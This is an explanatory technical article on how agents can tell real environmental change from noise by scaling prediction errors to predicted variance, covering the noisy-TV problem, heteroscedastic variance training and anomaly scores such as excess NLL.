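# Telling real change from random noise by scaling prediction error to predicted variance

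## Why a large prediction error need not mean that the environment has changed

Change detection is the problem of deciding, from a stream of observations, whether the rule that produces them has changed. An agent with a predictive model of its environment can attempt this by predicting each observation and comparing the prediction with what it then observes. The difference is the prediction error. A model that has learned its environment well mostly makes small errors, but the errors grow if a motor starts to slip or a door that used to open is now locked. The agent can therefore treat a large error as a sign that the environment has changed, and respond by exploring again, relearning, or asking a human for help.

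Prediction errors can be large even when the environment has not changed. When a model predicts the tosses of a fair coin, its error is as large on the ten-thousandth toss as on the first, so an agent that treats error as evidence of change will conclude on every toss that the coin has changed.

A model's predictive distribution is the set of probabilities it gives to the next observation, here usually described by a mean μ and a variance σ². The standard deviation σ, the square root of the variance, is roughly the size of error that the model predicts. An environment is stationary when its rule (the probabilities of each next observation, given the present situation and the agent's action) stays the same over time. Observations in a stationary environment can still vary. Television static, for example, differs from frame to frame even though the rule that generates it stays the same. A change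 point is a time at which the rule changes.

### Noise, ignorance and change

Noise is the part of the error that remains when the model is as good as it can be. *Making predictions in a changing world* illustrates this with a Gaussian, or bell curve. Someone who knows its mean and variance exactly still cannot say what the next draw will be. This unpredictability is called aleatoric uncertainty, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. A different kind of data might reduce it. For example, a coin toss is noise if a camera records only the landed coin, but perhaps less so if the camera films the flick of the thumb.

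Ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, is unpredictability due to what the model has not yet learned. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* distinguishes it from noise using the example of a pastry that tastes slightly different each time. Someone who has eaten it twice can't predict the next one exactly, both because the taste varies and because they have only a vague idea of the average. Eating more pastries gives them a clearer idea of the average, but the taste still varies as much as before.

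The remaining cause is that the rule the model had learned has changed. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2011), in *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty*, studied all three causes together in people. Their participants chose repeatedly among six gambles with unknown odds, which jumped from time to time. A loss could be bad luck, a sign that the participant had tried that gamble too few times to know its odds, or the first sign of a jump. Participants should keep their beliefs after bad luck, learn more when they have too little experience, and forget what they had learned after a jump. In the study's idealized Bayesian learner, strong evidence of a jump pushes the learning rate (the weight on the newest observation) towards 1, whatever it was before.

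Wilmes, Petrovici and colleagues (2025) give the example of a late bus in *Uncertainty-modulated prediction errors in cortical microcircuits*. A passenger who has learned that buses are unreliable has no reason to revise their expectations, but one who has learned that buses are punctual may reasonably suspect a new timetable. The error in minutes is the same for both passengers, but they had learned to expect different amounts of variation in arrival times.

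Different fields use different terms, which can hide that they share a problem. Researchers who study human learning tend to call noise "risk" or "expected uncertainty", ignorance "estimation uncertainty" or "ambiguity", and change "unexpected uncertainty". *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* adds "environmental noise" and "stochasticity" as names for noise, or aleatoric uncertainty.

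An agent never observes the causes separately. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, borrow a standard decomposition to show why:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Here noise is the spread of outcomes around their true mean. Bias is the gap between that mean and the model's average prediction across the training sets it might have had. Variance is how much the prediction would differ from one training set to another, so it measures ignorance and is distinct from the predicted σ². A sudden change in the environment shows up in the bias, because the model keeps predicting the old mean. But the agent sees only the total on the left-hand side, and cannot tell from a single total which term has grown.

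*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) gives a more practical list of causes: too few similar training examples, randomness in the thing being predicted, a model that is too simple or lacks necessary information, and a training process that fails to find the best model available. Change is not on the list, presumably because the Atari games in the experiments keep the same rules throughout. A change detector must still account for the last two causes. Errors from a model that is too simple persist however much data arrives, so for that model they behave like noise even if the world is not random.

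People also find it hard to tell real change from noise. When Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts left the jumps out of their instructions, participants remained unaware of them, according to exit questionnaires. Frequent jumps also made the ordinary riskiness of a gamble harder to estimate, even for the idealized learner.

### From curious controllers to a television in a maze

Researchers studying artificial curiosity first noticed the problem of noise that looks worth attending to. A curious agent gives itself an extra reward for observations that its model fails to predict. Schmidhuber (1991), in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, rewarded a controller for mismatches between its world model's predictions and reality. As the model learned from each mismatch, the reward would disappear, and the controller would move on to something it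 could not yet predict.

Schmidhuber's *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, published the same year (1991), describes the flaw in rewarding prediction error. In a non-deterministic environment, the controller will settle on whatever is "inherently unpredictable" and keep collecting reward there, although the model cannot improve. Schmidhuber rewarded improvement instead. He added a second module that learned to predict how wrong the world model would be in each situation, and used the change in that module's output as the reward. In an artificial world of 100 states, whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic, the model's error on the deterministic reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration.

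The second module is the more interesting one for change detection. One variant learns to output the expected squared error for each input, which is similar to the variance that modern models predict. Schmidhuber used it to steer exploration, not to flag changes.

That paper does not mention a television. The example had appeared by 2007, when *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) described an agent facing a screen of white noise, which it can neither predict nor compress. *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time* (2022) later used the screen to explain the 1991 remedy. The model's errors stay high but do not improve, so the agent gets no reward for watching, and static becomes as boring as a blank wall. This is now usually called the noisy-TV problem, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives "stochastic trap" as an alternative name.

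In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents by curiosity alone in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games. They did not observe the trap in the games, so they built one. Harri Edwards told Quartz, for its article *Give AI curiosity and it will watch TV forever*, that the idea came from the noisy-TV thought experiment. The researchers used a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, where the agent started in the room furthest from a goal and received an outside reward only on reaching it. The agent never found the goal in any trial without curiosity, but with curiosity it typically learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an additional action that switched the television to a random channel. This action, which Mavor-Parker and colleagues call a "remote control",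 let the agent produce unpredictable observations at any time.

The television drastically slowed learning but did not stop it altogether, since some agents still came to reach the goal consistently if the runs went on long enough. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, a plain-language account of the work, rightly says only that the agent "sometimes" gets trapped, and compares the agent to a gambler at a slot machine. The evidence is learning curves from one purpose-built maze, and the paper averaged three runs per curve by default. These results are enough to establish that the trap is real, but they give little indication of how often an agent would meet one by accident.

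It is clearer why this happens than how often it does. In principle, the reward in the maze was surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. In practice, Burda and colleagues used a Gaussian with a fixed variance, which reduces surprisal to squared error (up to constants). Such a model cannot represent one part of the maze as noisier than another. They also noted the deeper problem that even with a perfect model of the transitions, the agent would receive an average reward equal to their entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is, so it would still seek out the most random transitions available.

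In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) distinguish a television that is already on from one that the agent switches on itself. They describe robust exploration with either kind as an open problem.

### What a change detector needs that a curious agent does not

Curiosity rewards and change detectors must both avoid responding to noise, and many of the same methods work for both. But their purposes differ in ways that affect how they should be designed.

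A large prediction error can come from noise or from something the model has not yet learned, even when the environment has not changed. An agent that enters a room for the first time makes large errors, although the room has been the same all along. A curious agent should seek out unfamiliar rooms, but for a change detector these errors are false alarms. The detector has to discount both kinds of error and respond only when something the model used to predict well has stopped following the old rule.

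A television harms a curious agent by attracting it, which is why the remote control made such a good test, but it can harm a change detector just by being in view. The static adds to the prediction error even if the agent has no inclination to watch.

So the remedies from curiosity research only partly carry over to detecting change. When a rule changes, the model's errors rise, and learning progress turns positive only after the model has begun to learn the new rule. An alarm based on learning progress would therefore come late, and it might not come at all if the new rule were too hard for the model. Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues proposed in the second of their 2018 papers, can miss a rule change when every observation stays familiar. Instead of predicting what happens next, the agent trains one network to reproduce the output of another, frozen, randomly initialized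 network on the current observation. The correct output for each observation is fixed, and errors are high for observations unlike those seen before. If a switch that used to turn a lamp on now turns it off, the agent has already seen both a lit lamp and a dark one many times, so the error stays low.

*Fast adaptation to rule switching using neuronal surprise* models a network of neurons learning sequences of stimuli. When several stimuli can follow the present one, the surprise signal keeps a steady level above zero even after learning. When the rule behind the sequence switches, the activity of the prediction-error neurons shows sharp peaks. The steady level comes from noise, so an alarm should respond to departures from it. But this level differs between parts of an environment, so the same raw error can be normal in one part and a sign of change in another.

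### A clock and a television

Suppose an agent reads one number from a clock and one from a television at every step. The clock reading varies around its predicted value with a standard deviation of 0.1. The television shows static, and its reading varies with a standard deviation of 10. The agent's model has learned both means and both standard deviations correctly, and the noise is Gaussian. Then the clock jumps ahead by 0.5 and stays there, while the model keeps predicting the old time.

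Before the jump, the clock's average squared error is 0.1² = 0.01. Afterwards it is 0.01 + 0.5² = 0.26, of which 0.01 is still noise and 0.25 is squared bias. The clock's average squared error has grown 26-fold, but it is still tiny compared with the television's, which has stayed at 100.

No single threshold on raw squared error works for both the television and the clock. If the agent sets the threshold at 900, only television readings more than three standard deviations out will exceed it, but the clock would have to jump by about 30 to raise an alarm. If the agent lowers the threshold to 0.1 to catch the clock, the television exceeds it on about 97% of steps. Adding the two errors together doesn't help, because the total rises by only 0.25, while the television's squared error fluctuates from step to step with a standard deviation of about 141. The agent would have to average about 320,000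 independent observations to bring the uncertainty in the average down to the size of the rise.

The usual remedy is to divide each error by the deviation that the model predicted for it. The result is the standardized error:

z = (observation − μ) / σ

| Source | Predicted σ | Average squared error | Typical size of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock before the jump | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Clock after the jump | 0.1 | 0.26 | 5 |
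| Television | 10 | 100 | 1 |

After scaling, the television's errors look like those of the undisturbed clock, while the shifted clock's errors are much larger. An alarm that goes off whenever z is above 3 or below −3 would go off on about 98% of steps for the shifted clock, and on about 0.27% for both the television and the clock before it shifted.

To detect change, the prediction error should be divided by the standard deviation, not the variance. Wilmes and colleagues derive a division by the variance, but they use it to set how strongly an error should move a learner's estimate of the mean. Using it to detect change would overcorrect for noise. An ordinary clock error would score 0.1/0.01 = 10 and an ordinary television error 10/100 = 0.1, so a single threshold would again fail to work for both.

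Standardizing does not make every change visible. If the television's mean had shifted by 0.5 instead of the clock's, its z would have moved by only 0.05, and no single reading could reveal that. This seems to me-

*(Correction: the paragraph above broke off mid-sentence. It should be replaced by the two paragraphs below, which end the section.)*

Standardizing does not make every change visible. If the television's mean had shifted by 0.5 instead of the clock's, its z would have moved by only 0.05. That accurately reflects how small the shift is relative to the static, and detecting it would take a long run of readings.

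The gain also depends on the model's predicted deviations of 0.1 and 10 being correct. A model has to learn these from the sizes of its past errors. If it had predicted a deviation of 1 for the clock, the same jump would have scored 0.5 and been treated as ordinary jitter.

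## Training a model to predict the size of its own errors

Learning the right standard deviations from past errors is difficult because no observation comes with a label that gives its share of noise.

The usual solution is a heteroscedastic model, a network whose predicted variance depends on the input. For each quantity, the network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², and a final function keeps the variance positive. Nix and Weigend proposed training such networks in 1994, and Kendall and Gal applied the idea to computer vision in 2017. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) call the method the de facto standard but report a serious flaw in how these networks train.

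### The loss and its two terms

Training minimizes the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is the surprisal from the maze experiment under its more common name. For a Gaussian prediction of an observation y, it is:

NLL = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ² + constant

The first term is half the squared standardized error, z²/2. It shrinks as the predicted variance grows, so minimizing it alone would increase the variance without limit. The second term prevents this because it grows with the variance.

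The undisturbed clock's errors have a true standard deviation of 0.1. If the model predicts 0.1, the average NLL, without its constant term, is −1.8. It rises to about 0 if the model predicts 1, and to about 45 if the model predicts 0.01. Predicting a standard deviation ten times too small therefore raises the NLL far more than predicting one ten times too large.

If the mean is fixed and only the variance can change, the average loss at a given input is S/(2v) + ½ ln v, where v is the predicted variance σ² and S is the average squared error at that input. The derivative with respect to v is (v − S)/(2v²), which is negative when v is below S and positive when v is above S. The loss is therefore lowest when the predicted variance v equals the average squared error S.

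This result holds whatever the cause of the errors. S includes both the noise and the squared gap between μ and the true mean, whether that gap comes from too little data, too small a network or unfinished training.

For example, suppose the clock runs 0.5 fast on even steps and 0.5 slow on odd ones, and the model could learn this from the step number. A model that has learned the pattern has an average squared error of 0.01 and predicts a standard deviation of 0.1. A model that predicts the same time on every step has an average squared error of 0.01 + 0.5² = 0.26, and its best predicted standard deviation is about 0.51, because it counts the regular pattern as noise. If the clock later jumps by 0.5, z shifts by 5 in the first model but only by about 1 in the second.

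The loss favours the first model by ½ ln 26, or about 1.6. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the true mean and variance give the lowest possible NLL, but gradient descent may not find them.

### How learnable structure gets recorded as noise

Gradient descent adjusts each output in proportion to the derivative of the loss. For the mean, the derivative of the NLL at one data point is:

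(μ − y) / σ²

When the loss is half the squared error, each point's gradient with respect to the predicted mean μ is μ − y. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) divides this gradient by the variance the model currently predicts at that point.

If the network has learned the clock's alternation in the morning but not yet in the afternoon, a typical morning error of 0.1 with a variance of 0.01 gives a pull of 10, while a typical afternoon error of 0.51 with a variance of 0.26 gives a pull of about 2. The afternoon errors are five times larger and are the ones further learning could remove, yet they have only a fifth of the pull. As the morning fit improves, its variance shrinks and its pull grows. Seitzer and colleagues describe this as a "rich get richer" effect.

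Training with the negative log-likelihood (NLL) failed on a function that should be easy to fit, a sine wave of height 0.4 with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01. A network trained with squared error reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates, but one trained with the NLL had still not fitted the curve after 10 million. This held across random seeds, and no optimizer setting tested brought the root mean squared error (RMSE) below 0.1, when the best possible value was 0.01.

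Seitzer and colleagues found that the network first learned roughly the best straight line through the data and raised its predicted variance to match the errors. This state is fairly stable because the errors above the line balance those below it. The network then began to fit the wave from one end, and its predicted variance there fell. After that, the weighting favored the part already fitted over the rest of the curve. By the end, training behaved as if it drew each point in the unfitted part with a probability of about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 under uniform sampling.

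The same researchers found the problem beyond the sine-wave example, in models of the kind an agent would use. They trained networks to predict how an object would move, given the current state and the agent's action, in a simple one-dimensional environment and in a simulated robot-arm task. In the one-dimensional environment, training with the NLL produced very accurate predictions for easy data points but left a long tail of hard ones with large errors and high predicted variance. The researchers found that these hard points were the most important ones to model, because they captured non-trivial physical interactions. If objects started to respond differently to the agent, the difference would show up in just those interactions, where the inflated variance would hide it from a change detector.

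### Changing the weights

Seitzer and colleagues' remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each data point's loss by σ^(2β). Training treats this factor as a constant, so the network cannot lower the loss by manipulating it. The derivative for the mean becomes (μ − y)/σ^(2−2β). At β = 0 this is the ordinary NLL, and at β = 1 the variance cancels and the mean learns as it would under squared error. The clock example shows the effect on a typical error in each part of the day:

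| β | Error divided by | Pull in the fitted part (σ = 0.1) | Pull in the unfitted part (σ = 0.51) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | σ² | 10 | 2 |
| 0.5 | σ | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.51 |

The researchers recommend β = 0.5 as a starting point. In the one-dimensional environment, it cut the test RMSE from 0.0192 to 0.0064, close to the 0.0068 from squared-error training. In the robot-arm task, it cut the RMSE from 0.00163 to 0.00096. The likelihood of the test data also improved and varied much less between random seeds. The β-weighted loss no longer measures how good the model is, so anyone using it should monitor the ordinary NLL instead.

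Setting β to 1 is not always best, because dividing by the variance is useful when the noise is real. At β = 1, a typical television error of 10 affects a shared network's weights a hundred times as much as a typical clock error of 0.1, although the network has nothing more to learn from the television. During training, an unpredictable region looks the same as one the network has not yet learned, so any choice of β is a guess about which kind is more common.

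Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, objected that Seitzer and colleagues had never checked calibration, that is, whether the predicted variances matched the errors. They also proposed a stricter standard for the mean. Their baseline is the same network without the parts that serve only the variance, trained on squared error. A heteroscedastic model is "faithful" if its mean is at least as accurate as this baseline's.

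Their method meets the standard with two changes to training. It cancels the division by the variance in the mean's gradient, as β = 1 does, and it stops the variance output from altering any layers it shares with the mean. The mean then gets exactly the same updates as in the mean-only network, so the guarantee can be proved. However, the mean can never be better than the mean-only network's, as it occasionally was with β-NLL.

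One of Stirn and colleagues' tests used 500 data points, two of them far from the rest. A model trained with the ordinary NLL quickly fitted the main group but missed one of the isolated points badly, and raised its predicted variance there to account for the error. Setting β to 0.5 did not fully fix this, but β = 1 and the faithful method fitted both points. On 11 standard regression datasets, the ordinary NLL matched the best mean accuracy on one, β = 0.5 on seven, and the faithful method on all 11. Some of the gaps were large. On a naval propulsion dataset, with outcomes scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the RMSE was 0.533 with the ordinary NLL and 0.025 with the faithful method.

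Checking only the variance can mislead, because a model can predict the size of its errors accurately and still make errors it could have avoided. In the same results, on a dataset about the strength of concrete, the ordinary NLL gave a worse mean than the faithful method (an RMSE of 0.315 against 0.265) but a lower calibration error (0.006 against 0.028).

### When the predicted variance is too small

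A predicted variance that is too large hides real changes, and one that is too small causes false alarms. If a model predicted a standard deviation of 1 for the television when the true value is 10, about 76% of ordinary readings would have a z above 3 or below −3.

A model can be overconfident even though the NLL penalizes overconfidence heavily, because the penalty applies only to errors on the training data, and the mean has already been fitted to those data. For example, when a model estimates a mean from two readings, the squared distance of the readings from their own mean averages only half the true variance. In general, a linear model with p adjustable parameters and N training points has an average squared training error of (1 − p/N) times the noise variance. When p reaches N, the training errors vanish, however noisy the data are.

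Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019), in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, studied a local version of this problem, in which a region can have enough data to fit a mean but too little to fit a variance as well. If there is only one observation near some input and the mean can move to match it, the observation carries no information about the variance. Even if the mean is known, the best estimate of the variance is a single squared error, which for Gaussian noise falls below the true variance about 68% of the time.

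"Reliable training and estimation of variance networks" combines four changes to make predicted variances more reliable. It draws training batches from groups of neighbouring inputs, so that several errors inform each local variance estimate. It alternates between updating the mean and updating the variance. It replaces the single predicted variance with a distribution over variances, which turns the Gaussian into a heavier-tailed Student-t distribution. It also makes the variance approach a preset value far from the training data.

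By the paper's own count, the combination gave the highest test likelihood on 10 of 13 datasets, and the plain mean-and-variance network was the worst method on all 13. The neighbour batches and the distribution over variances contributed most. But the neighbour batches would be awkward for an agent, because the method searches the whole dataset for neighbours before training starts, and an agent's dataset keeps growing.

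Large networks make the collapse more extreme. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, analysed networks with enough parameters to fit every training point exactly. If the predicted mean passes through one observation, the first term of the NLL is zero for that point, leaving only ½ ln σ². That term falls without limit as σ goes to zero, so the loss has no minimum.

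The standard defence is regularization, a penalty on large weights. Wong-Toi and colleagues trained many networks while varying the overall strength of the penalty and how it was split between the mean and the variance. When the penalty on the mean was too weak, the predicted mean ran through every training point and the predicted variance vanished. Too strong a penalty flattened the mean, and the predicted variance then accounted for all the structure in the data as if it were noise. At weak overall regularization, the boundary between these failures was sharp, so a small change in a setting could take a detector from constant false alarms to missing almost everything.

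To find out whether this depended on the type of network, they replaced the networks with arbitrary smooth functions and penalized steepness instead of large weights. The same regions appeared. They also found a region where both mean and variance fitted well, which could be reached by searching along a single diagonal of the two settings instead of trying every combination.

Wong-Toi and colleagues report that models chosen this way usually matched or beat β-NLL, in some cases by large margins. On the concrete dataset, the average squared error of the predicted mean was 0.11 for their method and 15 for β-NLL. But the β-NLL figure had a standard deviation of 29 across six runs, which suggests that some runs diverged, and Seitzer and colleagues' results on this dataset show no such instability. The comparison is probably better evidence that tuning matters than that one loss is better than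 the other.

### Fitting the variance after the mean

All these remedies try to make joint training of the mean and the variance work. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) drop joint training in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*. They train an ordinary network to predict the mean, freeze it, and then fit the variance on held-out data. Because the network was not fitted to these data, its errors on them are about as large as they would be on new data.

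Jordahn and colleagues acknowledge that Nix and Weigend's 1994 recipe already had a phase in which a variance network learned from held-out data while the mean stayed frozen. The original recipe then trained both together, a step the new method leaves out.

Stirn and colleagues argued against fitting the mean first and the variance second, because someone has to decide when the mean has finished training and because a separate variance network has to relearn features that the mean network already has. Jordahn and colleagues avoid the relearning by computing the variance from the frozen network's internal layers with linear functions.

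The choice of layers matters because a network trained only to predict the mean may discard information needed only to predict the variance. Suppose that a television shows static when it is on and a uniform grey when it is off, and that the static averages out to the same grey. The best mean prediction is the same in both cases, so the last layers don't need to represent whether the set is on, even though the noise depends entirely on that. Earlier layers are more likely to have kept this information. Jordahn and colleagues, who credit the use of earlier layers partly to work by Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), found in their experiments that a variance fitted to a middle layer generally did better than one fitted to the last layer, and that a mixture of separate predictions from every layer generally did best.

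The researchers compared this method with jointly trained networks on molecular properties, ages in face photographs and two tabular datasets. The mean predictions were about equally accurate for all methods. The post-hoc variances were usually at least as good as those from joint training and sometimes much better, although β-NLL did better on a dataset of Californian house prices. The method needed little held-out data. For one molecular property, 200 points, about 0.2% of the size of the training set, were enough to beat the jointly trained networks.

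The method also works on models that would be too expensive to retrain. Jordahn and colleagues took two large chemistry models, each trained on at least 100 million molecules, and added variances using 10,000 held-out molecules. For one of them, the average test NLL fell from 0.29 with a single constant variance to −1.36 with the mixture. But feeding all the layers into one linear function gave an NLL of 2.07, worse than the constant variance. Even a simple variance model can be badly inaccurate, and detecting this requires a test on fresh data.

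Jordahn and colleagues also report that they mostly did not see the predicted means stall as Seitzer and colleagues described. When they trained until the mean stopped improving on held-out data, the ordinary NLL gave accurate means too. They suspect that others stopped training when the validation NLL was lowest, which can happen before the mean has converged.

That cannot explain the sine wave, where the fit was still poor after 10 million updates. Network size may be part of the explanation, since Seitzer and colleagues saw better results with larger networks and higher learning rates, and the 2026 experiments used large modern networks. The stall therefore seems real but less general than the 2022 results suggested, and it is still a concern for an agent with a small model.

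The variance collapse did appear clearly in the 2026 experiments. Without held-out data, the jointly trained networks predicted variances close to zero and had extremely poor test likelihoods. They often still gave noisier inputs larger variances, and multiplying all the variances by one constant repaired most of the damage. Multiplying every variance by c changes the average loss on held-out data to (average z²)/(2c) + ½ ln c, plus terms without c. By the same argument as before, the best constant is c = average z².

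### Errors that the network is too small to avoid

Measuring errors on held-out data avoids underestimating them, but it does not separate errors caused by noise from errors caused by a network too small to represent the true rule.

Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, tested what a learned variance does when a network is too small to fit the data. They generated 5,000 noise-free examples from y = x + sin(4x) + sin(13x) and trained networks of three sizes. The two smaller sizes could not fit the whole curve, but their learned variance was large where their predictions were wrong. A small network fits a simpler function and learns the remaining error as if it were noise. Methods designed to measure ignorance, such as ensembles, missed these errors, because networks that are all too small can make the same wrong prediction.

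The researchers then used the learned variance in Acrobot, a simulated gymnast swinging on a high bar. Their agent planned by simulating several steps ahead with a learned model. When the model had only a few hidden units, planning with it severely harmed learning. To address this, they gave less weight to simulated paths with high total predicted variance. With as few as 4 hidden units, the agent then eventually performed as well as one that did not plan, and it learned from less experience. Training the model with the NLL but weighting all simulated paths equally did not help, so the benefit came from using the variance.

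A model trained to predict the variance of its errors includes its own routine errors in that variance, along with the randomness of the environment. This mostly helps a change detector, because errors the model makes every day should not raise an alarm. But σ can then be much larger than the environment's noise, and where the model predicts poorly, only large changes stand out. A more accurate predicted mean makes the detector more sensitive, even if the environment is just as noisy.

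### A procedure for fitting and checking the variance

These results suggest the following order of work. It needs three sets of data, all from a period when the environment was not changing.

1. Train the mean on the first set with squared error, until its error on held-out data stops falling. Try a larger network as well. If its held-out error is clearly lower, the smaller network was leaving learnable structure in its errors.
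2. Freeze the mean and compute its errors on the second set. Fit the variance to these errors by minimizing the NLL, starting with a simple function of the network's internal layers and a small lower limit on σ².
3. On the third set, sort the predictions by predicted variance, divide them into groups of similar variance, and compute the average z² in each group. It should be close to 1 in all of them.

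An agent's successive observations resemble each other, so if neighbouring ones are split between the training and held-out sets, the held-out errors will look smaller than they should. Assigning each episode entirely to one set is safer. The variance predictor should also stay frozen once the detector is running, because further training could raise the predicted variance enough to hide a real change.

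The third step looks at each level of predicted variance because an overall average can hide errors that cancel. Suppose that the model gets both deviations wrong, in opposite directions:

| Source | True σ | Predicted σ | Average z² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Television | 10 | 7.1 | 1.98 |
| Both together | | | about 1 |

The overall average z² is almost perfect, but the detector would miss a clock jump of 0.5 and raise too many alarms about the television. Grouping the results by predicted variance separates the clock from the television and reveals both problems. If the average z² is roughly the same in every group, multiplying all the variances by that number is enough. Otherwise, the variance function needs refitting.

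How close a group's average z² should be to 1 depends on the size of the group. For Gaussian errors, the average of n independent values of z² has a standard error of √(2/n), which is 0.1 for 200 values and about 0.045 for 1,000. In a group of 200, an average of 1.1 is no cause for concern, but an average of 1.5 is.

The check can miss two kinds of fault. The model that ignored the clock's alternation would pass, because its predicted deviation of 0.51 matches its errors exactly. Only the comparison with a better mean in the first step would reveal this fault. The check also doesn't test the shape of the error distribution. If z were 0 on 99% of steps and 10 or −10 on the rest, its average square would be exactly 1, but it would exceed the ±3 threshold on 1% of steps, almost four times as often as a Gaussian would. Stirn and colleagues' calibration measure is stricter about shape. It divides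 each predicted distribution into bands and compares the share of outcomes in each band with the share the model predicted.

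## Turning an error into a score that noise alone does not raise

An agent that predicts a mean and a standard deviation still needs a rule for turning each prediction error into a score, which it compares with a threshold. For one threshold to work across the whole environment, ordinary noise must produce the same range of scores everywhere. Several common scores don't meet this requirement, even when every predicted standard deviation is correct.

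### Five scores for the clock and the television

Here e is the error, y − μ. The table gives the average of each score for the clock and the television, with the score's standard deviation under ordinary noise in brackets. The NLL figures now include the constant ½ ln 2π, about 0.92.

| Score | Formula | Clock before the jump | Clock after the jump | Television |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | e² | 0.01 (0.014) | 0.26 | 100 (141) |
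| Squared error minus variance | e² − σ² | 0 (0.014) | 0.25 | 0 (141) |
| Squared standardized error | z² | 1 (1.4) | 26 | 1 (1.4) |
| NLL | ½z² + ½ ln(2πσ²) | −0.88 (0.71) | 11.6 | 3.72 (0.71) |
| Excess NLL | ½(z² − 1) | 0 (0.71) | 12.5 | 0 (0.71) |

Only z² and the excess NLL give the undisturbed clock and the television the same average and the same spread.

Raw squared error fails on both counts, and choosing its threshold from data doesn't help much. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) sets its agents' threshold five standard deviations from the average reconstruction loss (the model's error in reproducing an observation) in the normal environment. This adapts the threshold to the environment as a whole, but not to its parts. For an agent that spent half its time watching the clock and half watching the television, the threshold would be about 609, and the clock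 would still have to jump by almost 25 to reach it.

Subtracting the predicted variance gives a score of σ²(z² − 1), which averages zero under noise but still fluctuates in proportion to σ². For a curiosity reward, which an agent adds up over many steps, a zero average is enough to make static unrewarding, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues use a reward of this form. But an alarm has to respond to individual scores or short runs of them. If its threshold were three standard deviations of the television's score, or 424, the clock would have to jump by more than 20 to trigger it.

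Plain NLL has the opposite fault, with the right spread but the wrong average. An ordinary television reading has an average NLL of 3.72, while a clock reading three deviations from its mean has an NLL of only 3.12. Even a television reading exactly at the predicted mean scores 3.22, so every television reading scores higher than that clock reading. NLL also depends on the units. Recording the same readings in units a thousand times smaller adds ln 1000, or 6.9, to every score.

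This offset does limited harm with one clock and one television, because it grows only with the logarithm of the noise level. An NLL threshold of 7.72 would give the television the same false alarm rate as a z threshold of ±3, and the shifted clock would still exceed it on about 77% of steps, compared with 98% for z. But the offset grows with the number of features. When an agent turns from 10,000 pixels with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 10,000 pixels with a standard deviation of 10, its total NLL rises by about 46,000, while ordinary fluctuations in that total have a standard deviation of 71. A threshold high enough to avoid false alarms from the static will then miss almost any change in the steady pixels.

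Some recent work, such as *Learning a Normal World Model for Few-Shot Boundary-Calibrated Abnormality Detection* (2026), still measures surprise with plain NLL and subtracts nothing from it. This is reasonable if the system is about equally predictable at all times.

### Subtracting the surprise that the model expected

The offset in the NLL is something the model can calculate in advance. If the prediction is right, z² averages 1, so the model should expect an NLL of:

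entropy = ½ + ½ ln(2πσ²)

This is the entropy of the Gaussian, which is −0.88 for the clock and 3.72 for the television. Subtracting it from the NLL cancels the logarithm:

excess NLL = NLL − entropy = ½(z² − 1)

The excess NLL averages 0 at any noise level. Its variance is always ½ under a Gaussian, because z⁴ averages 3, which gives z² a variance of 3 − 1² = 2 and half of z² a variance of ½. The excess NLL is also the subtracted score e² − σ² divided by 2σ². Subtracting σ² brings the average to 0, but the spread still changes with the noise level unless the score is also divided by 2σ².

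For a single Gaussian prediction, the excess NLL equals (z² − 1)/2, so an alarm can use either it or z². But the excess NLL, defined as NLL minus entropy, also applies to predictions of any shape. *Graph Enhanced Trajectory Anomaly Detection* (2025), for example, uses a non-Gaussian model that predicts which road segment a vehicle will take next. When many roads are plausible, each has a low probability, so raw NLL flags ordinary journeys. The paper therefore gives the NLL less weight when the prediction's entropy is high. Subtracting the entropy handles this case more directly. At a junction with ten equally likely exits, every exit has an NLL of ln 10, or about 2.3, which is also the entropy, so the excess is zero whichever exit the vehicle takes.

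The variance of the excess NLL under noise depends on the shape of the noise, but it has an upper limit for a large family of shapes. Fradelizi, Madiman and Wang (2015), in *Optimal Concentration of Information Content for Log-Concave Densities*, give a short proof that this variance is at most n for any log-concave density over n quantities. A density is log-concave if its logarithm never curves upwards. This includes the uniform, the Gaussian (where the excess has variance n/2) and the exponential (where it has variance exactly n), but not distributions with several separate peaks or very heavy tails. They also observe that shifting or rescaling the data leaves the distribution of the excess unchanged, so the choice of units doesn't matter.

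Their bound on large deviations gives a threshold that works without knowing the shape of the density. For one quantity, the chance that the excess reaches t is at most (1 + t)e^(−t). Keeping this bound below 0.27% requires a t of about 8.1, while a t of 4, the excess at z = ±3, is enough for Gaussian noise. For Gaussian noise, the higher threshold corresponds to about 4.1 standard deviations. The guarantee still assumes that the model has predicted the right density, whatever its shape.

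### Noise that is not Gaussian

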